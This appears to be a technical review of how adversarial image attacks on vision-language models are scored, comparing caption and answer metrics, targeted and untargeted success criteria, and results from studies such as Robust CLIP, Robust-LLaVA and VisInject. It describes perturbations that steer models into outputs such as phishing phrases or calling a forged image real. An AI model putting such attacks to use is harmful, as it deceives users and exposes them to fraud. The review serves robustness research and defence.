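$$g_k(s)=\frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)}\,\log\frac{|I|}{|I_k|}$$

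where $h_k(s)$ is the number of times the sequence occurs in the sentence, $|I|$ is the number of pictures in the dataset, and $|I_k|$ is the number of pictures whose references contain the sequence. The logarithm gives a common phrase such as "on a" little weight and a rare one such as "golden retriever" a lot.

For each sequence length $n$, the weights form a vector $g^n$. The program computes the cosine similarity between the caption $c$ and each of the $m$ references $s_j$, then averages over references and over the four lengths:

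$$\text{CIDEr}(c)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

The evaluation server for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that most of these studies use, offers a variant of CIDEr called CIDEr-D. It multiplies the score by 10, lowers it for captions whose length differs from the references, and gives no extra credit for repeating a phrase. Researchers usually multiply the score by another 100.

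On that scale a caption could in theory score 1000, but only by matching every reference, and people rarely word their captions identically. In practice the score has no fixed maximum. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) reports that the best model in 2023 scored 155.1 on COCO.

CIDEr is better at detecting complete failures than partial ones. Vedantam and colleagues showed people pairs of captions and checked how often the caption people preferred also had the higher CIDEr score. They used 48 references per picture, whereas COCO normally supplies five. The preferred caption scored higher in 99.7% of pairs in which one human caption belonged to a different picture, but in only 72.2% of pairs in which both captions were machine-written descriptions of the same picture.

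The standard score for questions about pictures is VQA accuracy, which compares the model's answer with the answers of ten people. In its usual form, an answer that $k$ of them gave earns $\min(k/3,\,1)$, so three matches earn full credit. VQA accuracy is much closer to a classifier's accuracy than CIDEr is, and a drop from 75% to 3% means that most answers stopped matching. But if all ten people give different answers, no answer can earn more than a third of full credit.

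### Why a fall in CIDEr is not a share of broken images

Two attacks can lower average CIDEr by the same amount but have different success rates. Suppose a model's captions for 100 pictures each have a CIDEr score of 100. One attack turns 50 captions into nonsense that scores 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Another makes every caption vaguer but still true, so that each scores 50. Both attacks reduce the average to 50, but if success means a false caption, the first succeeds on 50% of the pictures and the second on none.

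Pictures also contribute unequally to the average. A good caption scores very high when people describe the picture in nearly the same words, so an attack that ruins it lowers the average more than one that ruins an equally good caption of a cluttered scene. The weights also depend on the set of pictures, so the same caption can score differently in a sample of 100 than in a sample of 5,000.

Captions can score above zero even when they are unrelated to their pictures, because captions of different pictures share some ordinary phrases. When Schlarmann and Hein shuffled 1,000 human captions among the pictures 100 times, the average score was 3.01, with a standard deviation of 0.81. A score near 3 therefore means that the captions match the pictures about as well as captions assigned at random.

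### The 2023 attacks on OpenFlamingo

Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model with about 9 billion parameters and a CLIP image encoder. Their untargeted attack raised the loss on one human caption of the picture. Their targeted attack lowered the loss on a sentence they chose, and they counted it as successful only if the model's output contained that exact sentence. Both attacks used APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD used in AutoAttack. The table gives results for 100 COCO images at a budget of 1/255, a change too small for a user to notice.

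| APGD steps | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

The model scored 84.01 on a larger sample of 1,000 unaltered images, so 100 steps were enough to remove most of the score. But a tester who stopped at 100 steps would have concluded that targeted attacks seldom work. The figures in both columns were still changing at 5,000 steps, so neither final figure is a limit.

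Schlarmann and Hein could run only 500 steps on the larger sample. CIDEr fell to 9.59 at 1/255 and to 1.69 at 4/255, below the score for shuffled captions. One caption for a picture of giraffes was "spider web" repeated over and over, which had less in common with the references than a random human caption would. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, accuracy fell from 34.72% to 1.92% at 1/255 and 1.14% at 4/255.

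The success of targeted attacks depended heavily on the target sentence. With 500 steps at 1/255, "Please reset your password" appeared in 51.66% of outputs, but a longer sentence about side effects of vaccination appeared in only 4%. At 4/255, the rates were 100% and 83.8%. Schlarmann and Hein did not use CIDEr for these attacks because it would give the target's words less weight.

### The Robust CLIP evaluation

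An attack that defeats an undefended model may be too weak to test a defended one. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Robust CLIP* when they tested FARE, which retrains the CLIP encoder to give an altered image nearly the same representation that the original encoder gave the unaltered image. The retrained encoder can replace the original in LLaVA-1.5 or OpenFlamingo without any change to the language model.

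They attacked 500 pictures from each dataset. For captions the procedure was:

1. Run 100 APGD steps against one of the picture's five human captions, using half-precision arithmetic, which is faster but less exact.
2. Score the resulting caption. If it scores below 10 on COCO, or below 2 on Flickr30k (another captioning dataset), stop attacking that picture.
3. Otherwise, repeat with the next human caption until all five have had a turn.
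4. If the picture still scores above the threshold, find the human caption that led to the lowest score. Start from the altered picture that this attack produced, and attack the same caption again in more exact single precision.

For questions, Schlarmann and colleagues set the threshold to zero and used the five most frequent of the ten human answers in the attacks. They then added targeted attacks towards the answers "Maybe" and "Word".

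The procedure searches for the worst result on each picture, much as AutoAttack does for classifiers. Attacking five wordings also makes it less likely that a correct paraphrase survives. The search stops once a COCO caption scores below 10, so very low averages, such as 3 and 4, all mean that the attack ruined almost every caption.

Schlarmann and colleagues compared this procedure with the 2023 attack on 200 pictures at 4/255. On undefended OpenFlamingo, the two attacks lowered the CIDEr score to 1.1 and 2.9, so either would have seemed adequate. With the FARE encoder, the older attack lowered the score to 55.6 and the new one to 21.7. The new attack took 40 minutes on average, while the older one took more than five hours.

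The next table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. TeCoA is an earlier way of retraining CLIP that relies on image labels. Both defences in the table were trained against changes of up to 4/255.

| Encoder | COCO CIDEr, unaltered | at 2/255 | at 4/255 | VQAv2 accuracy, unaltered | at 2/255 | at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
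| TeCoA | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

Both defences clearly help. FARE leads on captions, while TeCoA's lead of about one point on the 500 attacked questions is well within sampling error. The scores for unaltered pictures come from the full datasets, so the "before" and "after" columns do not cover the same pictures. Schlarmann and colleagues could have reported the share of COCO captions whose scores ended below 10, which would have given an attack success rate with a stated criterion.

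The targeted attacks used six target strings with 25 pictures each, 10,000 APGD steps, and the exact-string criterion. All 150 attempts succeeded against the undefended model at both 2/255 and 4/255, and none succeeded against this version of FARE. With 500 steps, the success rate against the undefended model at 2/255 fell to 59.3%.

### Robust-LLaVA and the 2026 re-test

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, argued that brief retraining of CLIP limits how robust the encoder can become. They took much larger encoders that had already gone through adversarial training (training on attacked images) with web-scale data, and trained the rest of LLaVA to work with them. Their untargeted test followed the Robust CLIP procedure on 500 pictures per dataset. These are the CIDEr scores on COCO:

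| Model | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with original CLIP | 126.49 | 5.81 | 3.57 | 2.41 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 117.26 | 54.54 | 35.14 | 18.03 |
| Robust-LLaVA, largest encoder | 110.40 | 89.68 | 76.59 | 47.12 |

Robust-LLaVA kept 69% of its captioning score under attacks at 4/255 and 43% at 8/255. The percentage of captions that became false could be higher or lower than the percentage drop in score. On VQAv2, the model's accuracy was 49.28% at 4/255 and 34.52% at 8/255.

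The targeted test used 10,000 attack steps and paired three target strings with 25 COCO pictures, giving 75 attempts at each budget. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against the undefended model at all three budgets. Against FARE, it succeeded 0% of the time at the two smaller budgets and 12% at 8/255. Against Robust-LLaVA, it never succeeded. With 75 attempts, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%, even for this one attack.

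Malik and colleagues also scored the captions that models produced under targeted attack. FARE's average CIDEr fell from 93.7 at 2/255 to 53.9 at 8/255, while Robust-LLaVA still scored 109.58 at 8/255. Most of FARE's captions did not contain the attacker's string, so an attack can damage answers considerably even when its targeted success rate is near zero.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), three members of the same group, returned to these defences in June with *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They retrained FARE at a higher image resolution to match the other encoders and tested each model with two attacks. The single attack ran 100 APGD steps against one human caption or answer, and the ensemble was the multi-stage procedure from Robust CLIP. All attacked scores in the next table are for 8/255.

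| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO CIDEr, unaltered | Single attack | Ensemble | VQAv2, unaltered | Single attack | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.30 | 6.34 | 1.63 | 75.46% | 26.34% | 0% |
| FARE | 108.69 | 48.55 | 17.91 | 67.10% | 35.72% | 19.12% |
| AdvXL-G (Robust-LLaVA's largest) | 108.42 | 72.16 | 45.30 | 67.50% | 39.50% | 32.36% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.31 | 80.96 | 53.14 | 72.38% | 45.26% | 37.60% |

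Under the ensemble, FARE scored 17.91, close to the 18.03 reported in 2025, and the largest Robust-LLaVA encoder scored 45.30, compared with 47.12. The author groups overlap, so this confirms the earlier results less strongly than an outside replication would. AdvXLCLIP-L, which was trained on attacked images paired with text and skipped the later training on image labels, scored higher still. When the language model was also trained on attacked images, the COCO score under the ensemble rose to 56.16.

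A weak attack can make every model look too robust and still understate how much a defence helps. The single attack overstates the robustness of all four models. It leaves the undefended model with 26.34% accuracy on VQAv2, while the ensemble reduces that accuracy to zero. It also understates the benefit of FARE, which scores 9 points higher than no defence under the single attack and 19 points higher under the ensemble.

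The two studies report different results for targeted attacks on FARE at 8/255. The 2025 study reports 12% success, but Malik and colleagues (2026) describe such attacks as largely successful. The higher resolution may explain this, since it gives the attacker more pixels to change and required a newly trained encoder. Scores on unaltered pictures also vary between papers. LLaVA-1.5 with an undefended CLIP encoder scored 115.5, 126.49 and 121.30 on COCO in the three studies, so a ten-point difference between papers may be unrelated to robustness.

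### Scores that measure overlap and scores that measure meaning

Like CIDEr, ROUGE-L, a score from research on text summaries, depends on shared wording. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of this series divided by the length of the answer, and recall is the length of the series divided by the length of the reference. The reported score is usually their F1, which is twice the length of the series divided by the combined length of the answer and the reference.

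BERTScore is designed to compare the meanings of two texts. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers that depends on its context. BERTScore then pairs each list with its closest match from the other text, so synonyms can earn credit.

The original CLIPScore needs no human caption, since it measures the similarity between CLIP's representations of the model's caption and the picture. The tester has to use the unaltered picture, because many of the attacked models contain a CLIP encoder, and an altered picture that causes errors in the model could also distort the score.

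In an invented example where overlap does not reflect meaning, the human caption is "A brown dog is lying on the grass in the park."

| Caption | True of the photo? | ROUGE-L (F1) | Two-word sequences found in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A brown cat is lying on the grass in the park." | no | 0.91 | 8 of 10 |
| "Retriever resting outdoors on a lawn." | yes | 0.12 | 0 of 5 |

ROUGE-L scores the false caption much higher than the true one. CIDEr would too, even though it gives "dog" more weight than "the", because the true caption shares no sequence of two or more words with the reference. BERTScore should narrow the gap by matching "lawn" with "grass". It may still score the false caption higher, since "cat" and "dog" occur in similar contexts and every other word matches the reference. CLIPScore is the most likely to rank the two correctly because it compares them with the picture.

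The choice of score can change how large an improvement appears. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, tested a new untargeted white-box attack on 100 ImageNet pictures at very small budgets, roughly 0.5/255 to 1.3/255. On Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, the attack did 8% to 20% more damage than the strongest rival attack as measured by BERTScore, and 31% to 98% more by ROUGE-L. They compared each answer with the model's own answer to the unaltered picture instead of a human-written one, so a correct paraphrase counts as damage.

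CLIPScore's scale can make a large effect look small. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) uses a version that compares the model's captions with human ones. For undefended LLaVA-1.5 7B, an attack with a budget of 2/255 lowered this score from 0.858 to 0.753, a 12% drop. In the Robust CLIP study, CIDEr fell by 97% for the same kind of model at the same budget. Part of the difference comes from the attacks, but the score probably contributes too, because any two captions of everyday photographs have something in common. Shuffling the captions, as Schlarmann and Hein did, would show how much of the 0.753 comes from this overlap.

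### Attack strength and hidden gradients

Like measured robust accuracy, all these scores are upper bounds, and they can be far too high if a search is too short or follows the wrong gradients.

*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) describes a targeted attack on undefended Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. The target was the short caption "A coconut," and the perturbation budget was 16/255, eight times the budget at which every targeted attack on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded. The attack worked on 38 of 200 COCO images. The paper classed another 153 as "resistant" because the loss in the attack's first stage, which used only the image encoder, was still above a cut-off after 500 steps. Qwen2.5-VL may well be harder to steer than LLaVA. But attacks on LLaVA at 2/255 were also well short of full success after 500 steps, so a longer attack might succeed on some of the resistant images.

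A useful check on an attack is to raise its budget against an undefended model. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, and the model's score should soon approach its floor. Xu and colleagues found that plain PGD lowered undefended LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 from 86.2% to 44.5% at 2/255 and only to 39% at 8/255. Schlarmann and colleagues had lowered it from 74.5% to 2.9% at 2/255 and 0.0% at 4/255. The different starting accuracies suggest that the questions or scoring differed somewhat, but this can't explain a gap of about 40 points. Xu and colleagues also measured 70.3% for the released FARE encoder at 2/255, where its developers had found 35% to 41%.

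This matters for PDA, the defence that Xu and colleagues propose. PDA rewrites the user's question in several ways, breaks each version into simpler questions, and combines the answers. It reached 75.4% under an attack that left the undefended model at 44.5%. PDA may be a real improvement, but the attack probably missed many damaging changes both with and without the defence.

PDA also shows how a defence can hide gradients from an attacker. If a separate language model rewrites the question at random each time, the gradient that PGD computes for one wording may not help with the next. Attackers usually get around this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the loss over many random versions and follows the gradient of that average. Xu and colleagues tried EOT with random rewordings, random breakdowns into simpler questions, and both together, and PDA's accuracy fell only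 to 70–74%. However, the undefended model kept 40–42% accuracy under the same attacks, so these searches were also weak.

Some evaluations don't use the defence's gradients. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) presents a defence for CLIP that works while the model is running, and tests it with PGD, AutoAttack and other attacks, all computed on the undefended model. More steps or a stronger algorithm cannot make up for this, because the attacker never searches for a change that defeats the defence. In the Robust CLIP study, LLaVA with the FARE encoder scored 105.3 on COCO images that the attack had computed at 4/255 on undefended LLaVA, which is as good as its score on unaltered images. When the attack used FARE's own gradients, the score was 40.9.

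Simple defences often look best under weak attacks. An earlier study found that changes to the prompt, such as a warning that the picture may have been altered, made undefended models more robust. When Malik and colleagues tested such changes again in 2025 with the ensemble attack at 4/255, the best of four raised undefended LLaVA's CIDEr on COCO from 2.98 to 5.32. Both scores are close to the score for shuffled captions.

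Random noise held up better in the 2026 re-test. Adding it to each picture before the model processed it raised the score of an otherwise undefended LLaVA from near zero to the level of models with robust encoders, even when the attacker used EOT to average over the noise. The noise did not protect against attackers who had full access and adapted their method to the whole defence. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend it only as a practical measure against attackers who know the model but not how the user alters the picture beforehand.

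## Experiments that separate a changed answer from a chosen answer

An average score such as CIDEr doesn't show how many answers an attack changed, or how many of the new answers were what the attacker wanted. Some studies count both, and the first count ranges from about two to more than sixty times the second.

### The 2017 captioning attack

The distinction is older than today's chat assistants. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked Show-and-Tell, an early captioning neural network, on 1,000 COCO photographs. They had full access to the model and penalised the overall size of the change to each image instead of capping the change to each pixel. In one experiment the new caption had to match a chosen caption word for word, and in another it had to contain one, two or three chosen keywords in any order. With the keywords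 "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", the model captioned a picture of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee."

The exact-caption attack succeeded on 95.8% of pictures, and the attacks using one, two and three keywords succeeded on 97.1%, 97.5% and 96.0%. Requiring only keywords made little difference, partly because the exact captions were easy targets. Chen and colleagues took them from captions the model had written for other pictures, since a captioner can only produce the kinds of sentence it learned in training. Many failures were near misses. When the three-keyword attack failed, the caption still contained about 1.5 of the keywords on average.

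A third experiment had a much lower success rate despite a much looser criterion. Chen and colleagues used two standard classifier attacks to make the captioner's image-recognition network choose the attacker's label. Both attacks worked every time on that network alone. They then gave the altered pictures to the full captioner and counted an attack as successful if the caption contained any word from the label or from the broader categories up to five levels above it, so "food" counted for "broccoli". The two attacks succeeded on only 34.5% and 22.4% of pictures, whereas an attacker who optimised for a whole sentence could make the captioner produce it almost word for word.

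### Untargeted and targeted criteria

Later studies use at least seven criteria. In the table, the photograph shows a golden retriever, the clean answer is "A golden retriever lying on grass," and the attacker wants "A cat sleeping on a sofa."

| Criterion | The attack succeeds if the answer… | Example of a success |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: lower score | matches the reference answers less well than the clean answer did | "Retriever resting on a lawn." |
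| Untargeted: different answer | differs from the clean answer in wording or, in stricter versions, in meaning | "An animal outdoors." |
| Untargeted: false answer | says something untrue about the picture | "A poodle lying on grass." |
| Targeted: exact string | contains the attacker's sentence | "A cat sleeping on a sofa." |
| Targeted: keyword | contains a chosen word, here "cat" | "A cat lying on grass." |
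| Targeted: same meaning | means the same as the attacker's sentence | "A kitten asleep on a couch." |
| Targeted: same topic | is about the same kind of thing | "A pet resting indoors." |

Two studies of the same task can use different rows, as in visual grounding, where a model draws a box around an object named in the prompt. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the drop in accuracy as the untargeted success rate. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) counts a success when the new box overlaps too little with the box the model drew on the unaltered picture. If that first box was wrong, the attack can succeed under the second rule without lowering accuracy. Among the targeted criteria, the last row is the closest match to the judge prompt in *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), because that prompt gives credit for a shared topic and allows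 extra content.

Some of these criteria imply others:

- An answer that consists only of the attacker's sentence also contains its keywords, has its meaning and is on its topic. An answer that merely contains the sentence may go on to contradict it.
- An answer with the same meaning is on the same topic, but it may lack the keyword, as "kitten" does.
- If the score against fixed references falls, the wording must have changed. A change of wording doesn't always lower the score.
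- A false answer differs from the clean answer, provided that the clean answer was true. It can still score well, as the caption that put a cat in the place of a dog did under ROUGE-L.

In classification, every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but this can fail for text because the attacker's target may not be a claim about the picture. If the model writes "A golden retriever lying on grass. Visit www.example.com," an attacker who wanted the link has succeeded, and the description is still true. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) uses "Unknown" as a target, and a model that answers "Unknown" hasn't said anything false either.

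An answer can also contain both the target and the original object. "A dog and a cat on the grass" is false, but it doesn't count as an untargeted success if the criterion requires the answer to omit the dog. The untargeted rate is therefore a reliable upper bound on the targeted rate only if the untargeted criterion counts every difference from the clean answer and the clean answers don't already contain the target.

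### Both rates for the same attack method

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Ilan Zini, Boussad Addad and Katarzyna Kapusta attacked the image encoders of four open models and used a small model to judge one-sentence descriptions of the altered images. The table gives their results with changes limited to 0.05 of the brightness range (about 13/255).

| Model | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
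|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

The four models look almost equally vulnerable by their untargeted rates, but Granite-Vision is about twenty times as vulnerable as Phi-3.5-Vision by the targeted rates. In one successful targeted attack, Granite-Vision described a military tank as an ambulance.

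The low targeted rates don't prove that Phi-3.5-Vision resists control. The targeted rate was no higher (1.6%) with four times the budget, which suggests that the search was weak. The attack ran for only 50 steps and tried to match the encoder's output for the target picture.

The random pairing of pictures also made the task harder. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) supports this for classifiers, finding that attackers reach labels similar in meaning to the original much more easily than distant ones.

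The gaps are smaller in *SGHA-Attack* (2026), which lists separate rates for fooling a model and for reaching the target. Five earlier attacks on UniDiffuser, a model that converts between images and text, fooled it 72.3% to 94.4% of the time and reached the target 18.0% to 52.3% of the time. The two rates can also rank attacks differently. MF-it fooled the model slightly more often than AdvDiffVLM (91.1% against 90.2%) but reached the target less often (48.2% against 51.9%).

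### VisInject

The largest gap comes from *VisInject*, in which Pang Liu and Yingjie Lao (2026) tried to make four open models include a chosen phrase in their answers to harmless questions. The seven phrases included "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number". The attack had two stages:

1. For each phrase, they optimised an artificial image that would make a group of two, three or four models produce the phrase, whichever of 60 questions the user asked. With three groups of models and seven phrases, this gave 21 images.
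2. A separate, previously trained network, AnyAttack, converted each artificial image into a faint pattern, which they added to seven ordinary pictures within a budget of 16/255. This gave 147 altered pictures.

For each altered picture, they then asked every model in its group 15 questions about it and paired each answer with the same model's answer about the unaltered picture. The group sizes add up to nine, so there were 7 × 7 × 9 × 15 = 6,615 pairs.

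A program compared the two answers letter by letter and counted them as different if their similarity was below 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, separately graded how much the content had changed and whether the new answer contained anything related to the attacker's phrase. The program counted 66.4% of answers as different, while the judge found a substantial or complete change in 46.6%. Only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and two (0.030%) contained the phrase itself.

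Even the two strongest cases count only because the criterion accepts a near match. In the example that Liu and Lao print, the model wrote "http://www.example.com" without the word "visit", which an exact-string criterion would reject. Another 17 answers contained a close relative of the phrase, such as "account number" for "card number". The other 31 contained only a fragment of the theme, such as "PRESIDENT" when the phrase was about a stolen election.

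#### The effect of BLIP-2

The overall percentages depend heavily on one model. The last row of the table recalculates them without BLIP-2.

| Model | Answer pairs | Changed (string) | Changed (judge) | Any target content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.91% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.95% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.56% |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
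| All four | 6,615 | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.76% |
| Without BLIP-2 | 4,410 | 99.5% | 70.0% | 1.13% |

BLIP-2 accounted for exactly a third of the pairs and never changed its answer, while the other three models almost always did. The 66.4% therefore mostly reflects the other three models' share of the pairs. Liu and Lao also report that the rate of changed answers rose from 50.0% to 66.2% to 74.7% as the group grew from two models to three to four, and they conclude that larger groups disturb more models. But BLIP-2 was in every group, so the other models' share of the pairs rose from one half to two thirds to three quarters, which explains almost all of the increase.

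Liu and Lao's appendix shows that BLIP-2 just repeated the question, whether or not the picture was altered. This is a simpler explanation than their suggestion that BLIP-2's design filters out the attack. If a model doesn't describe the picture, altering the picture can't change its description. The test setup failed, so the result isn't evidence about whether BLIP-2 is robust.

#### The size of the gap

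Liu and Lao describe the gap between changed answers and target content as roughly 90-fold, but at one point they attach this figure to the judge's 46.6%. It fits only the string measure's 66.4%, which is about 88 times the 0.756% rate for target content. The judge's 46.6% is about 62 times that rate. Removing BLIP-2 leaves both ratios unchanged because it shrinks the denominator of every rate equally. The 62-fold gap is the better summary because it compares two judgements about content, while the string comparison also counts rewording.

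DeepSeek's reliability as the judge is uncertain, but its errors are probably too few to close the gap. The "human labeller" that Liu and Lao refer to was another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which labelled 100 sampled pairs and 10 hand-picked examples of target content. The two models agreed fairly well on target content, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). DeepSeek missed two of three close relatives of a phrase and two of six thematic fragments. If it missed half of all such answers in the full experiment, the true rate would be about 1.5% instead of 0.756%.

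False alarms are harder to rule out. DeepSeek raised none in roughly 100 answers that Claude labeled free of target content, but its false positive rate could still be as high as about 4%, several times the 0.756% under study. People could settle this by reading the 50 answers, which Liu and Lao have released. They could also score each answer against the six phrases its picture was not meant to produce. If "PRESIDENT" appeared as often when the attacker's phrase was about a discount, it would be a side effect of scrambled images.

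The counts also give little support to the claim that target content clusters on documents and screenshots. Four of the seven pictures were documents or screenshots, and they account for 29 of the 50 cases, or about 7 per picture. The three photographs account for the other 21, also 7 per picture. The clustering is clearer among the stronger cases, and both answers that contained the phrase itself came from a screenshot of computer code.

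#### Random noise as a control

Liu and Lao report no test with random noise of the same size, so we can't tell how many of the changed answers needed an attack. The models ran without sampling, so an unaltered picture would always give the same answer. But the answers were about 150 words or word fragments long, and if noise changes one early word, everything after it can change too, which would count as a success under the string measure. The judge's measure is less affected by this problem, but it could still be affected because noise of 16/255 may make small text in a screenshot harder to read.

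In *When Alignment Fails* (2025), a study of models that control robots, Gaussian noise alone led to failure in an average of 48.46% of tasks.

#### What the low target rate applies to

Liu and Lao argue that published success rates of 60–80% for similar attacks mix up disturbing an answer with delivering a chosen phrase. Their data show that the rates for these two outcomes can differ widely. The data don't show that the earlier rates were inflated, because the attacks were different and some of those rates measured compliance with harmful requests.

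Combining two methods may itself explain the low target rate. AnyAttack's network was trained to convert ordinary pictures into noise, but not to preserve a particular phrase. Liu and Lao accept that this stage probably erases much of the wording. An attack that optimises the final picture for the phrase can do far better; the exact-string attacks on LLaVA succeeded every time at 2/255. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) reports a 93.88% success rate on BLIP-2 for another attack that changes only the picture, although comparing that figure with VisInject's would require the same success criterion.

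### Adding the target without removing the original

An attacker who replaces one scene with another needs the model to report the new object and stop reporting the old one. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Binchi Zhang, Apurva Narayan and Atrisha Sarkar (2026) tested these two requirements separately. Their white-box attack alters an image so that its encoding matches a target image's encoding, position by position, at the input to the language model. They then asked the model what the main object was, whether the target object was present, and whether the original object was present. Their strict criterion requires the model to name the target object, confirm that it is present and deny that the original is present, with every answer in coherent language.

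| Budget on Qwen3-VL | Confirms the target | Meets the strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

At 4/255, about 42% of the altered pictures led the model to confirm the target but failed the full test. Results for Qwen2.5-VL were similar. By contrast, a rival method, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from an untargeted attack, made the model deny the original object more often than name the target. As the method's budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255, the denial rate rose from 7.5% to 31%, but the model named the target as the main object only about 0.5% of the time.

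Even an answer that counts as a strict success can keep part of the original scene. In one example, the model described the target's tabby cat lying on the stone steps from the original photograph. The attack reached these high target rates with a smaller budget than VisInject's, so vision-language models do not always show a large gap between changed and chosen answers. The tasks differ, however, because the target here was an object in a picture and VisInject's was a phrase.

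### Hiding one object

Privacy protection calls for a criterion between "any change" and "a chosen answer". In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) altered pictures so that a model would overlook one object and still describe the rest. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which each model had detected the object, and after the attack they asked each model whether the object was in the image. LLaVA still detected it in 1.7% of pictures, BLIP-2 with a T5 language model in 6.1%, and InstructBLIP in 10.5%.

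A model that has started answering "no" to everything would also pass this test, so evidence that the rest of the description survives is essential. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues compared captions from before and after the attack by turning each into a list of numbers and computing the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical captions. The averages were between 0.30 and 0.51, depending on the model and the method of comparison. These were higher than the averages for a rival attack, but they are weak evidence that the descriptions stayed intact.

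These similarities are hard to interpret because nobody knows what a perfect attack would score. The hidden regions covered over 60% of the picture on average, so a good caption of the remainder should differ a lot from the original. A very high similarity can even mean that the attack hid too little. One version of the attack on LLaVA had a caption similarity of 0.73 by one method, but the model still detected the object in 58.3% of pictures, and some captions replaced the hidden object with a related one, such as "bird" for "hen". Asking about specific objects outside the hidden region would directly measure whether the model could still describe the rest of the picture.

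The main experiments also had no perturbation budget. When Brachemi Meftah and colleagues imposed a limit of 20/255, BLIP-2 detected the object in 30.8% of pictures, up from 6.1% without the limit. The attack still had a large effect, which is another reason not to conclude from VisInject's zero that BLIP-2 is immune. However, this experiment used a slightly larger budget than VisInject, a different language model, and an attack designed for BLIP-2's own encoder.

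### Changing a verdict, and the choice of denominator

Some vision-language models judge whether a picture is real or fake and explain their verdict. With only two verdicts, changing the answer is nearly the same as getting a chosen answer, as it is for a two-label classifier, because the only wrong verdict on a fake picture is the one the attacker wants. In *JECA²*, Qian (2026) attacked a forgery detector called SIDA with 3,000 tampered images at 8/255. The success rate was 80.3% when the attacker could change only the image, and 87.2% when the attacker could also change the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. Changing those numbers requires inside access to the system, so 80.3% is the fairer figure to compare with other image attacks.

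Qian counted only the images that the model had first judged fake. Otherwise the detector's own mistakes would have counted as successful attacks. The choice matters more for less accurate models. When Qian tried the altered images on GPT-4V, it had correctly judged 2,361 of the 3,000 forgeries as fake before the attack, and 14.6% of those, about 345, came out as real afterwards. The same results can produce quite different rates:

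| What counts as a success | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First judged fake, now judged real | 2,361 images first judged fake | 14.6% |
| First judged fake, now judged real | all 3,000 forgeries | 11.5% |
| Not judged fake after the attack | all 3,000 forgeries | about 33% |

The last row assumes that GPT-4V still misses the 639 forgeries it missed at first. It is the closest to 100% minus robust accuracy because it includes the model's ordinary errors. The first row isolates the attack's effect, but each model is then tested on different images, and for a weak detector these may be only the most obvious forgeries.

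GPT-4V could also give an ambiguous answer, which Qian counted as a failed attack. That makes sense if the attacker wants the model to call the picture genuine. But an attacker who only needs the forgery to escape notice might be satisfied with "I cannot tell", and for that purpose the rule understates the danger. Under the same rule, the success rates were 11.9% for Claude 3 Opus and 18.2% for Gemini Pro.

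Qian ran a control that VisInject lacks, using random noise of the same size. The noise changed 2.7% of correct verdicts on average across the three assistants, so the attack itself accounts for roughly 9 to 15 percentage points. Those assistants are several generations old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

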